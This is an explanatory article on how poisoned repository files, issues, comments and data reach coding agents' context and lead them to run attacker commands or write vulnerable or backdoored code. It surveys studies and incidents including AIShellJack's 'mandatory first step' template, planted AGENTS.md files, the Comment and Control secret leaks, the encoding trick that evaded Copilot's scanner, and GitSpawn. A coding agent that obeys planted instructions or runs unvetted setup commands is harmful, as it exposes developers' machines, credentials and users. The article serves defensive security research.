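# Prompt injection and insecure code generation when poisoned source code enters a model's context

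## How source code becomes model context, and two ways it can do harm

AI coding tools use a large language model to write, complete or edit source code. A coding assistant suggests code, which a developer accepts or rejects. A coding agent can also take actions such as editing files, running commands or installing packages. Before the model answers, the tool gives it a body of text called the context, which contains the developer's request, open files, code from elsewhere in the project and the output of any commands the agent has run.

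Strangers may have written much of that text. An ordinary project mixes the developer's code with code from colleagues, outside contributors and open-source packages. Poisoned source code is code, comments or project files that an attacker has altered so that a model reading them will do harm. The model may follow an instruction hidden in such a file. It may also write exploitable code because of what it has read, sometimes even when the file contains no instruction.

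Poisoning training data is a different attack, in which someone plants crafted code in the material a model learns from. The flaw becomes part of the model and reaches everyone who uses it. Poisoning context leaves the model unchanged and affects only requests whose context includes the altered text.

### How a tool assembles the context

Most coding assistants build the context in a similar way, which *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes in a survey of 142 security studies. ("Vibe coding" means stating requirements in plain language and leaving much of the implementation to a model.) The assistant starts with the developer's goal and adds instruction files, which are notes in the project about how a model should work there. It then adds relevant material such as source files, issue reports, configuration and compiler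 messages. Large repositories exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, so the assistant has to select what to include. The model reads this context and replies with code or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. The host program carries out the request and adds any error messages, test failures and logs to the context for the next round.

Coding agents often use simple methods to select what enters the context. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents as released in July 2026. The agents searched for text, parsed files into syntax trees, matched file names and picked up certain Markdown files automatically. A file can therefore enter the context because it has the right name, sits in the right folder or contains a word the agent searched for. None of the agents looked up code by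 vector embeddings, the numerical summaries of meaning that many document-search systems rely on. Jha and colleagues give more prominence to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches material from a store and adds it to the context. The sample of eleven agents can't establish how common that design is, because it leaves out editor products such as Cursor.

Tools load the Markdown files as guidance, although anyone who can commit to the repository can change them. Claude Code looks for files named CLAUDE.md. Codex joins every AGENTS.md file from the project's root folder down to the working directory. When Mistral Vibe or OpenCode reads a source file, it can also load an AGENTS.md file from a folder above that file. OpenCode also accepts instruction files from remote addresses.

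Assistants inside a code editor follow a more rigid routine. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) intercepted the network traffic between such assistants and their models. For each action, such as "complete the code here", the assistant filled a fixed template with snippets from the repository and sent the result as a flat string. None of the seven products they surveyed marked who had written each part of the string.

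Long sessions make it even harder to tell where text in the context came from. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that compacts older material when the context approaches its limit. Seven of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model summarise the earlier conversation at that point. A summary can repeat a claim from a poisoned file after the file's text and name have dropped out of the context.

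### One sequence, no enforced authorship

The model receives the assembled context as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Jha and colleagues describe it as a single sequence with "no enforced separation between instructions and data". But tools do label parts of it with role tags, which show whether text came from the system's operator, the user or a tool. Each role is supposed to carry a different degree of authority.

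Models do not reliably follow those tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of models that read identical text under different tags. When applied to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role whose style it imitated, regardless of its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

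Some agents add their own warnings. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands wraps repository text in markers that label it untrusted. Hermes does the same for untrusted tool results. It also scans context files for known injection patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds one. A third agent, Pi, has no protection against injection through context files, according to its documentation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts delimiters, role labels and warnings as good engineering practice, but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

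Such labels are also coarse, since a single marker around all repository text does not distinguish a line by the project's founder from one by a contributor who joined last week. A context may include some provenance (a record of who wrote a piece of text and where it came from), but nothing compels the model to act on it.

### How far a bad output can travel

The consequences depend on what the tool may do without human approval. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what the tool is authorized to do and what a human still approves.

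| Level | What the tool may do | What a human still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggest the next tokens or lines in the open file | Every suggestion |
| L1, guided generation | Write pieces of code when the developer asks for them | Which pieces go into the project |
| L2, multi-file editing | Look through the repository and suggest changes to several files at once | Each batch of edits |
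| L3, tool-using agent | Run commands, tests, package installs and external tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plan, write, test and submit changes | The finished result |
| L5, self-directed agent | Start maintenance and improvement work unprompted | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

Security changes most at L3 and L4. At L3 the tool starts executing actions, so a flaw can immediately affect the developer's machine or a build server. At L4 the human reviews only an outcome, such as a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into the shared code), and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same agent may run at L2 on a cautious developer's laptop and at L4 unattended in the cloud.

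### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Early discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants text where a model will later retrieve it and needs no access to the victim's conversation.

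In one test, Greshake and colleagues placed an injection in a comment inside a software package and opened the package in an editor running GitHub Copilot. The injection stayed active until Copilot's selection routine dropped the comment from the context. It could work, but it was very sensitive to the surrounding text and much less effective in larger applications. They also suggested, but did not test, a subtler method in which small changes to documentation, such as extra examples of what not to do, would bias a model towards writing vulnerable code.

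Whether a sentence is an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address. That sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, and a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The system's policy on whom to trust also matters, since the same request may be proper from a colleague and hostile from an outsider.

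This judgement is unusually hard in software projects because their documentation is full of genuine commands. A README instruction to run a setup script is a normal step when the developer has asked the agent to set up the project. The same instruction is an injection if an attacker planted it and the agent reads it while fixing an unrelated bug.

### Insecure code generation

Insecure code generation occurs when a model writes vulnerable or malicious code, whatever the cause. Vulnerable code works as intended but contains a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Malicious code, such as a backdoor, directly serves the attacker's purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as software "intended to perform an unauthorized process".

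When a model writes code after someone else has manipulated what it read, it is easier to classify the code as vulnerable or malicious by what it does when it runs than by intent. A login page that doesn't limit password attempts is vulnerable, even if an attacker arranged the omission, because it causes no harm until someone exploits it. If the page instead sends each password to an outside server, it is malicious from its first use.

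Models also write vulnerable code when nobody has attacked them. Jha and colleagues attribute this to code generation rewarding code that runs and satisfies the literal request, which usually doesn't mention security. They cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications. A vulnerable function in a poisoned project is therefore poor evidence of an attack by itself. An experiment has to show that the same request would have produced safer code with the clean version of the file in the context.

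### A database search function

Suppose a developer asks a coding tool for a function that searches a website's questions by their text. An attacker has altered a helper file in the project that contains database code, and the tool adds that file to the context. Štorek and colleagues used a similar search function when they demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot.

The attacker hopes for a SQL injection vulnerability. Programs query most databases in SQL, and a carelessly written program inserts the visitor's search term directly into the SQL text. The following Python lines show that method and the safe alternative.

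```python
# Vulnerable: the search term becomes part of the SQL text
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM questions WHERE body LIKE '%" + term + "%'")

# Parameterised: the search term travels separately, as a value
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM questions WHERE body LIKE %s", ["%" + term + "%"])
```

For an ordinary search, both lines return the same questions. With the vulnerable line, however, a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by their own SQL. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the search term and executes what follows, which may let the visitor read or change other data. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer defines all the SQL first, with a placeholder for the search term, and passes the term in afterwards. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard reference for web developers, recommends this method because the database can then distinguish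 code from data whatever the visitor enters.

SQL injection and prompt injection share a name because both begin with trusted instructions and untrusted text in one string. David C warns security staff against taking the comparison further. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and has no equivalent of the query's placeholders for data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

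In the search function, one attack can also lead to the other. An attacker's comment in the helper file steers the model into writing the vulnerable line, which is prompt injection. The developer accepts the line, and months later a visitor to the finished website, not necessarily the person who poisoned the file, exploits it through SQL injection.

### What the attacker plants, and where the harm falls

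Two questions help to place any attack of this kind: what form does the planted content take, and where does the harm occur? In the helper file, the planted content could take four forms:

- an instruction, such as a comment telling AI tools to run a script from the project, or to build queries by joining strings;
- a meaningless string, which looks like noise to a human reader but which the attacker has found to push a model towards the vulnerable line;
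- an innocent-looking edit, such as a new name for a variable, which is a semantics-preserving change because the program behaves exactly as before;
- a flawed example, such as a working function that looks up users with an unsafe query, which the model may copy.

Jha and colleagues draw a broader distinction between prompt injection, which corrupts the instructions an agent follows, and context poisoning, which corrupts the premises from which it reasons. They note that context poisoning needs no instruction, since a plausible but subtly insecure code example is enough. The comment fits the first category and the unsafe user lookup fits the second. The renamed variable fits less well because, although it may change what the model infers about the project, the file contains no false statement and no faulty code. The meaningless string is even harder to classify, because a reader can find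 neither a command nor a premise in it.

The harm may occur at once, through an action by the agent, or later, when somebody runs code that contains a weakness. A planted comment can cause either kind. A comment that tells the agent to run a script can do damage during the session, but only if the tool can execute commands (L3 or above). A comment that asks for string-built queries can work even on an autocomplete tool at L0, provided that the developer accepts the suggestion. The developer, colleagues and code scanners may still catch the flaw in review, although the function returns the right search results.

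Researchers measure the two harms differently too. They can check an agent's log to see whether it ran a forbidden command. To count a vulnerable search function, they have to establish that the code works, that an attacker could exploit it, and that the poisoned file caused the vulnerability. They report both harms as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which the attack reached its goal, but a 60% rate for commands and a 60% rate for vulnerable functions do not describe the same degree of danger.

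## Repository content that makes a coding agent run commands

Prompt injection is easiest to recognise when a coding agent reads an instruction planted in a project file and immediately runs a command because of it.

### From planted text to a running command

Suppose the developer of the question-search website downloads a file of coding rules for the project. An attacker has added an instruction to run a diagnostic script before any other work. When the developer asks the agent to tidy up the database code, the agent loads the rules into its context together with the code. The model has no reliable way to tell the attacker's instruction from the genuine rules, so it may plan to run the script first. If it does, it requests the shell command, and the host program starts the script.

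The script runs under the developer's account, so it can read and change whatever the developer can. This often includes cloud passwords, the source code of other projects, and SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that a planted instruction doesn't need to contain code. Neutral wording is enough, such as a request to perform some task for debugging purposes. They argue that the same instruction does less harm in a chatbot because it produces only text, which a person can read and reject. Developers who approve each command keep some of that protection, but many turn on automatic approval to avoid interruptions. Liu and colleagues also describe a GitHub Copilot flaw in which instructions hidden in source files could lead the assistant to change the editor's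 settings and turn on automatic approval of terminal commands.

### AIShellJack

The same group had measured the attack a year earlier in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Their framework, AIShellJack, plants an instruction in a project, gives a coding editor an ordinary task and logs every command the editor runs.

They took their attacks from Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small test commands that security staff use to check whether their monitoring would catch an intruder. Each test matches a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The researchers selected tests for Linux, kept the plain-language descriptions and deleted telltale words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration", which gave them 314 payloads covering 70 techniques. Most payloads only described an action, such as creating a new user, so the model had to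 work out the command. The researchers used a standard template to introduce each payload, with a heading that marked it as a mandatory first step, followed by a remark that it was for debugging.

The researchers put the payloads into five coding-rule files from a popular public collection on GitHub and paired each file with a real open-source project written in TypeScript, Python, C++ or JavaScript. They tested two editors, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, both with automatic approval switched on. In each test, a script opened the editor, asked it to refactor the project according to the rules and gave it 180 seconds. Each test ran once.

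The team compared editors and models on the TypeScript project:

| Editor and model | Attack success rate | Ran no commands | Ran only ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% | 12.1% | 4.5% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
| Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 11.5% | 44.9% |

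Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the planted instruction in roughly three-quarters of tests in Cursor and two-fifths of tests in Copilot. In Copilot it still ran commands in most tests, but often only those the refactoring called for. The paper gives two different success rates for Cursor with Gemini, and its outcomes for Cursor with Claude add up to almost 104%. Small differences in its table therefore mean little, but the gap between the editors is too large to dismiss for that reason. The product around the model evidently affects whether the attack succeeds, though both editors are closed-source and the researchers couldn't determine which part of Copilot made the difference.

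Results also varied by project. With Cursor choosing the model, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five.

The software counted an attack as successful if a single element of the logged commands matched the expected command and did not come from routine setup. This lenient test could count ordinary refactoring as a successful attack, since refactoring also uses search and file-reading commands. The paper reports no comparison runs with clean rule files, but a manual check partly makes up for this. Two of the researchers reviewed 339 of the 2,826 results and found that the software had classified 99.1% correctly. In 89.6% of the successful attacks, the editor had carried out the whole intended action.

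Even a fully successful attack was not always harmful. One payload listed the computer's environment variables. Another overwrote the file that controls who can log in by SSH, leaving its contents unchanged, to show that the editor could write to it. The rates therefore measure how often an editor followed an attacker's instruction more than how much damage would result.

Payloads for gaining initial access to a system had the highest success rate, 93.3%, but there were only three of them per project. Cursor carried out 91.1% of the "discovery" payloads, which look for information about the system, compared with 68.2% of those aimed at passwords and other credentials and 62.7% of those meant to secure lasting access. The rate for sending data out was 55.6%, based on only nine payloads per project. Because the model writes the commands itself, it can adjust them, so the attacker doesn't need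 to know in advance where files are stored, as they would with a fixed script. When a payload asked for Amazon cloud credentials, Cursor first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to users' home folders and finally listed the folder where such credentials are normally stored.

In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, the researchers varied the wording. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded across different developer requests, even when the request did not mention the rule file. The template's wording mattered more, as 17 of the 20 attacks succeeded with the "mandatory" heading alone and none succeeded with the debugging excuse alone. Moving the instruction to another part of the file left the count at 19. In this sample, then, the attack depended on the heading's claim to priority and not on the debugging excuse. The headline success rates apply to only one template, and another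 attacker's wording could do better or worse.

The models showed some resistance. In one test, Gemini, running in Cursor, described a change to the machine's login configuration as sensitive and asked the user to review it, but still proposed the command. Removing the agent's terminal access does not end the attack, because an attacker can plant instructions to write harmful code instead of running a command.

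### A planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's machine

These figures describe products from mid-2025. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, describes a more recent case in *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026). Its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious package on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. The company traced the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where someone had started the agent.

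The instruction was therefore in neither source code nor a repository. As in the AIShellJack tests, though, the agent loaded an instruction file from its working folder and followed it. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) adds that the 13-kilobyte file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. Forever's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, so the incident shows a real agent following a planted instruction but not the harm that would have resulted.

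Forever Security could not establish how the file reached the folder. It showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose the file's name and contents, which is one possible route. NVIDIA has described another route, in which a compromised software library writes a malicious AGENTS.md when it detects that Codex is running.

The company then ran the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex fetched and ran the live package. Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of Forever's attempts and Claude Code in about half, according to rulestack in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Newer products have clearly not made such attacks rare, although these rates come from a company that sells monitoring, and its test differed too much from AIShellJack for a direct comparison. About half of the company's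 customers had run a coding agent in a Downloads folder.

npm has removed the package, but the route remains open. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. That is true of the present design, but a vendor could change it, for example by having the agent ask before it loads instructions from a downloads folder. One recent change went the other way. Since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports. For users, David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, recommends never starting an agent in Downloads and treating instruction files like code that is about to run.

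### Comment and Control

Coding agents also run on servers, where no developer is watching. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request or issue (a bug report or feature request). Some projects use it to have an agent review proposed changes or respond to issues. These jobs often have access to secrets, such as the project's API keys, and anyone with a GitHub account can usually write the text that the agent reads.

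In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three such agents, two of them tested with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan (2026), in *Comment and Control*, describes how each agent leaked its own credentials through GitHub:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inserted the title of a pull request directly into its prompt. A malicious title led it to list the running processes together with their secrets, which it then posted on the pull request as a "security finding".
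- Google's Gemini CLI Action read the title, body and comments of an issue. Instructions planted there led it to publish its API key in a public comment.
- GitHub's Copilot agent received its instructions in an HTML comment inside an issue. GitHub hides such comments when it displays the page, so the maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request.

Copilot had more protection than the others. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, scanned its changes for credentials and restricted its network connections. The attack bypassed all three protections. Shell commands could still inspect other processes that held the secrets, encoding the output hid it from the scanner, and the agent sent the result as an ordinary commit to GitHub, a destination the firewall had to allow.

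None of this text was in source code. Some secondary accounts get this wrong. For example, *Comment and Control*, by spbavarva, places the instructions in "ordinary code comments". The mistake is easy to make because the attack is named after comments on GitHub. An attacker who hides text in source code has to get that code into a project or persuade someone to open it, whereas here the attacker only had to file an issue or open a pull request. For the Anthropic and Google agents, that alone could start the job. By default, GitHub limits the exposure by withholding secrets from pull requests that come from outside copies of a repository, but some projects override this.

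Source code can carry the same kind of instruction. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, spread prompt injections through a library's source code and needed no rule files, plugins or other configuration. When asked to check the library's security, Claude Code in its "auto-mode" and Codex in its "auto-review" setting ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. A security review is hard to protect because the agent has to read the suspicious text.

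The vendors' fixes for Comment and Control were partial. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked the command that lists processes and expanded its security documentation. Guan points out that other commands expose the same information, and recommends giving each agent a short list of permitted tools. GitHub called the exposure of secrets a known limitation of its design and said it was looking for ways to restrict that exposure further. All three companies paid bounties, but *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none issued a public advisory or a CVE, an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws.

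Microsoft found that Anthropic's general-purpose GitHub action kept secrets from shell commands but not from the agent's file-reading tool, which could still read the API key. In June, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) disclosed another weakness in the action that could have compromised any repository using it. Attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations involved.

### A setup error with a harmful remedy

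A repository can lead an agent to run a harmful command even if the repository contains no instruction that looks out of place. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They prepared a repository for an invented deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get the tool running.

The setup notes listed two ordinary steps, installing the requirements and then running an initialisation command. Claude Code installed the requirements and tried to use the tool, which stopped with an error. The error message gave the initialisation command as the fix, and Claude Code ran it. That command started a script that looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and executed its contents. The attacker controlled the record, which contained a command that opened a remote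 shell with the developer's access to the machine. The terminal showed only two routine status messages.

The repository did not contain the final command, which the attacker could replace at any time without changing the repository. But it did contain the script that fetched text from a stranger's server and executed it. A careful reviewer would object to that script whatever the server returned, and Claude Code could have opened it before running it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate their case when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

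Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable. 0DIN calls it indirect prompt injection, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* describes "indirect prompts hidden in a repository". Text from a stranger did lead the model to run a command, but the developer had asked the model to set up the project, and following the project's setup notes is the normal way to do that. Unlike in AIShellJack, the planted text did not compete with the developer's request; instead, the attacker deceived the model about what the command would do.

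The attack resembles an ordinary Trojan horse, a harmful program that poses as a useful one, because a human developer following the same notes would have suffered it too. The agent made the deception easier because it treated the error as a routine problem and never questioned the fix.

Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from everything else might still run the initialisation command, because the user had in effect requested it. Hall and Engelbrecht propose that agents show what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script downloads. They mention no fix by Anthropic. They also describe only one demonstration, which doesn't show how often Claude Code would inspect the script or stop.

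### Git settings that run before the model does

Some attacks on coding agents bypass the model entirely. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that spread through GitHub in June 2026 and used two methods to get a setup script to run. It added a rule file with an instruction for agents to run the script, which is prompt injection. It also added an editor task that started the script as soon as someone opened the folder in Visual Studio Code, with or without an agent.

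In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of the second type in seven coding agents, among them Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Its researcher Francisco Rosales named them GitSpawn. They rely on Git, the program that tracks changes to a project's files. Git's core.fsmonitor setting names a helper command that speeds Git up by reporting which files have changed. Git reads the setting from the project's configuration file and runs the command during routine operations, such as checking the project's status.

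Coding agents run those checks when they start, to find out which version of the project they are in. If an attacker has put a harmful command in the setting, Git runs it with the developer's permissions. The agent's sandbox and permission prompts do not apply because, as the security website grith notes, the command runs as a child process of Git rather than of the agent. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the command ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, at the first keystroke in Grok Build, and before the user had logged in to Qwen Code.

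GitSpawn is not prompt injection, because no model follows any text. Git reads the setting and carries it out as Git's developers intended. In Qwen Code, the command could run before the user had access to a model, and a simple script that checked the project's status would also trigger it. Heaton quotes Manifold as saying, "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." Labeling untrusted text or training a model to resist every planted instruction can't prevent the attack, so the agent's developers have to change how the agent starts Git.

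Published accounts sometimes conflate the two. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 article, cite a Claude Code flaw as evidence of the danger of prompt injection. The flaw let a project configuration file run code before the trust dialog appeared, without the developer typing anything. As they describe it, the flaw is closer to GitSpawn than to AIShellJack. Datadog Security Labs describes two similar routes, one in Codex and one in Claude Code, that work after the developer has trusted a project but need no response from the model.

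According to HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*, GitSpawn does not work through an ordinary clone, because cloning does not copy a repository's Git configuration file. The attacker has to deliver the project in a zip archive, in a synchronised folder or on a removable drive. An earlier Cursor flaw that Manifold found did work through cloning, because the command came from a file that Git tracks and copies with the project. Cursor fixed that flaw within three days of the report but published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*.

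The Hacker News reported in *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) that four of the eight GitSpawn flaws had no patch when Manifold published them. ThreatCluster's *GitSpawn Vulnerabilities Allow Code Execution in AI Coding Agents* listed Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build as still vulnerable on 1 September. Hermes has since merged a fix. Codex was affected up to version 0.130.0, and users of Goose, another of the agents, need version 1.44.0 or later.

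According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), the software company Sonar found such a flaw in Claude Code in April and Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and a second path was still open on 1 September. The editor Visual Studio Code had closed off the same type of flaw in 2021.

Switching core.fsmonitor off in Git's global settings, as CraftedSignal (2026) recommends, does not protect users from a repository that turns it on, because the repository's own setting overrides the global one. An agent can avoid the problem by disabling the feature in each Git command it runs, since command-line options override the repository's configuration.

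## Planted instructions that make the model write insecure code

Prompt injection can do harm even when the coding tool runs no commands, because the attacker can tell the model to write harmful code and rely on the developer to run it.

### A backdoor in a data-analysis script

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, simulated this with an AI assistant built into a code editor. The user wanted a program to analyse posts they had collected from the social network X, and attached a sample to show the format. One post contained a fake error message, followed by instructions telling the assistant to get the user to run code that contacts the attacker's server, fetches a command and executes it. The instructions also told the assistant to disguise the server's address and find a natural excuse for including the code.

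The assistant wrote the analysis program and added a function named `fetch_additional_data`. The function appeared to collect more data, but it fetched a command from the attacker's server and ran it. This makes the program malicious, not merely vulnerable, because the attacker's command runs as soon as the user runs the function.

The attached file entered the conversation as an earlier user message, with the same role tag as the user's typed request, so even a model that gave every role the right authority would have treated the attacker's post as the user's own words. The model worked out the details itself, as in the AIShellJack tests, so the attacker didn't need to know which programming language the user would choose.

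Unit 42 describes one simulation, in which the planted text was in a data file rather than source code. It doesn't give a success rate or name the assistant. The simulation shows that the attack is possible, but researchers would need many tasks and a way to score the results to measure how often models follow planted instructions to write insecure code.

### Trusted and untrusted regions of the context

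Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, ran an experiment of that kind at the University of Oxford, with comments in source code as the carrier and vulnerable code as the harm. Their threat model divides the context into two regions. Region D holds what the developer wrote: the request, any instructions and the developer's own code. Region U holds everything untrusted, such as imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples, code from dependencies and the output of other tools. The model then draws its completion from the distribution

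π(· | D ∪ U)

The probability of each possible completion depends on the merged contents of D and U. An instruction in U therefore has the same standing as one in D unless something outside the model separates them. A secure assistant would follow instructions in D and treat U only as material to reason about, a property Munir and colleagues call provenance-aware instruction handling.

Their attacker can write only to part of U. The attacker might post a snippet on a forum, add a comment to a library, commit to a shared repository or supply text that another tool later places in the context. The developer makes an ordinary request, such as to finish a file, and does not read every imported line. The attack succeeds if the model follows the planted comment while carrying out that request and writes a weakness into the developer's project.

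### Seven hundred insecure comments

The team wrote 700 small, unfinished request handlers in Flask, a Python framework for websites. In each one, a value supplied by a visitor is about to reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query. A comment marked as a to-do item, an instruction or a task describes insecure code to fill the gap. In one case, the described code would run any operating-system command the visitor names. The handlers cover ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser) and path traversal (which lets a visitor reach files outside the intended folder).

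For comparison, the models completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Both conditions used the same surrounding prompt, which described the model as a code completion assistant and instructed it to complete every part marked by such a comment and return only the finished code.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Four were base models, trained only to predict text, and six had received further training to follow instructions. Each model produced one completion per task by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

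Five detectors then examined each completion:

- Bandit, a widely used scanner for Python code;
- a taint analyser, which traces a visitor's input through the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation unchecked;
- a set of hand-written patterns for known weaknesses;
- a detector for passwords and keys left in the code;
- Phi-3, a small language model that judged whether the code was insecure.

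Each finding had a severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), and each completion took the severity of its worst finding. Munir and colleagues counted a completion as vulnerable if its severity was 2 or higher, so a single medium finding from any detector was enough, even if it was not the weakness requested in the comment.

The models wrote vulnerable code in 77.4% to 92.3% of the Flask scenarios and in 1.7% to 5.1% of the ordinary tasks.

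| Model | Type | Vulnerable, ordinary tasks | Vulnerable, insecure comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 7B | Base | 3.6% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-base, 6.7B | Base | 4.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-base, 7B | Base | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base, 3B | Base | 4.4% | 92.3% |
| StarCoder2-Instruct, 3B | Instruction-tuned | 5.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, 6.7B | Instruction-tuned | 3.0% | 85.0% |
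| Granite-3B-Code-Instruct, 3B | Instruction-tuned | 3.7% | 86.7% |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro, 3B | Instruction-tuned | 1.7% | 84.1% |
| CodeLlama-13B, 13B | Instruction-tuned | 2.9% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | Instruction-tuned | 3.6% | 84.7% |

The study summarises each row in two ways. The susceptibility shift is the attack rate minus the ordinary rate, and the susceptibility ratio is the attack rate divided by the ordinary rate. The instruction-tuned Granite-4.0-H-Micro, for example, wrote vulnerable code in 589 of the 700 Flask scenarios and in 12 of the 700 ordinary tasks:

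- shift = 84.1% − 1.7% = 82.4 percentage points
- ratio = 589 ÷ 12 = 49.1

Its base version wrote vulnerable code in 646 scenarios and 31 ordinary tasks, a shift of 87.9 points and a ratio of 20.8. The instruction-tuned version wrote vulnerable code less often in both conditions, yet its ratio is more than twice as high because the divisor, its count for ordinary tasks, is very small. The shift is therefore the better measure for comparing the models.

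Instruction tuning made little difference overall. The base models averaged 86.5% and the tuned models 84.5%. Munir and colleagues had set a margin of ten percentage points in advance for treating the two groups as practically the same. The 2.0-point difference had a 90% confidence interval from −5.5 to +9.5, just inside that margin. With only ten models, the test could not have supported a much narrower margin.

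Three of the tuned models can be compared more cleanly because their base versions are also in the set. Tuning lowered the rate by 2.7 points for DeepSeek, 3.7 for Qwen and 8.1 for Granite 4.0. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models specialised in code did no better than general ones.

Between 86.2% and 91.0% of the vulnerable Flask completions had a high or critical finding. The researchers also repeated the count without the hand-written patterns, in case these matched the requested weaknesses too closely. The attack rate fell to about 62–79% for eight models and to about 46–54% for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-13B, while the ordinary rate stayed between 2% and 5%. The recount depends heavily on Phi-3, which by itself flagged 71.0% of the vulnerable completions, compared with 21.4% for Bandit. Munir and colleagues consider language models unreliable judges of vulnerabilities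 when used alone. However, Phi-3 rarely flagged code from the ordinary tasks, so indiscriminate flagging can't explain the gap between the attack and ordinary rates.

### Compliance and injection

The Oxford experiment fits its own threat model poorly in one respect. The threat model assumes that the developer asks for one thing and a stranger asks for something worse in a comment, but in the experiment the comment was the only statement of the task. The prompt told the model to complete whatever the comment described, and there was no competing request in region D.

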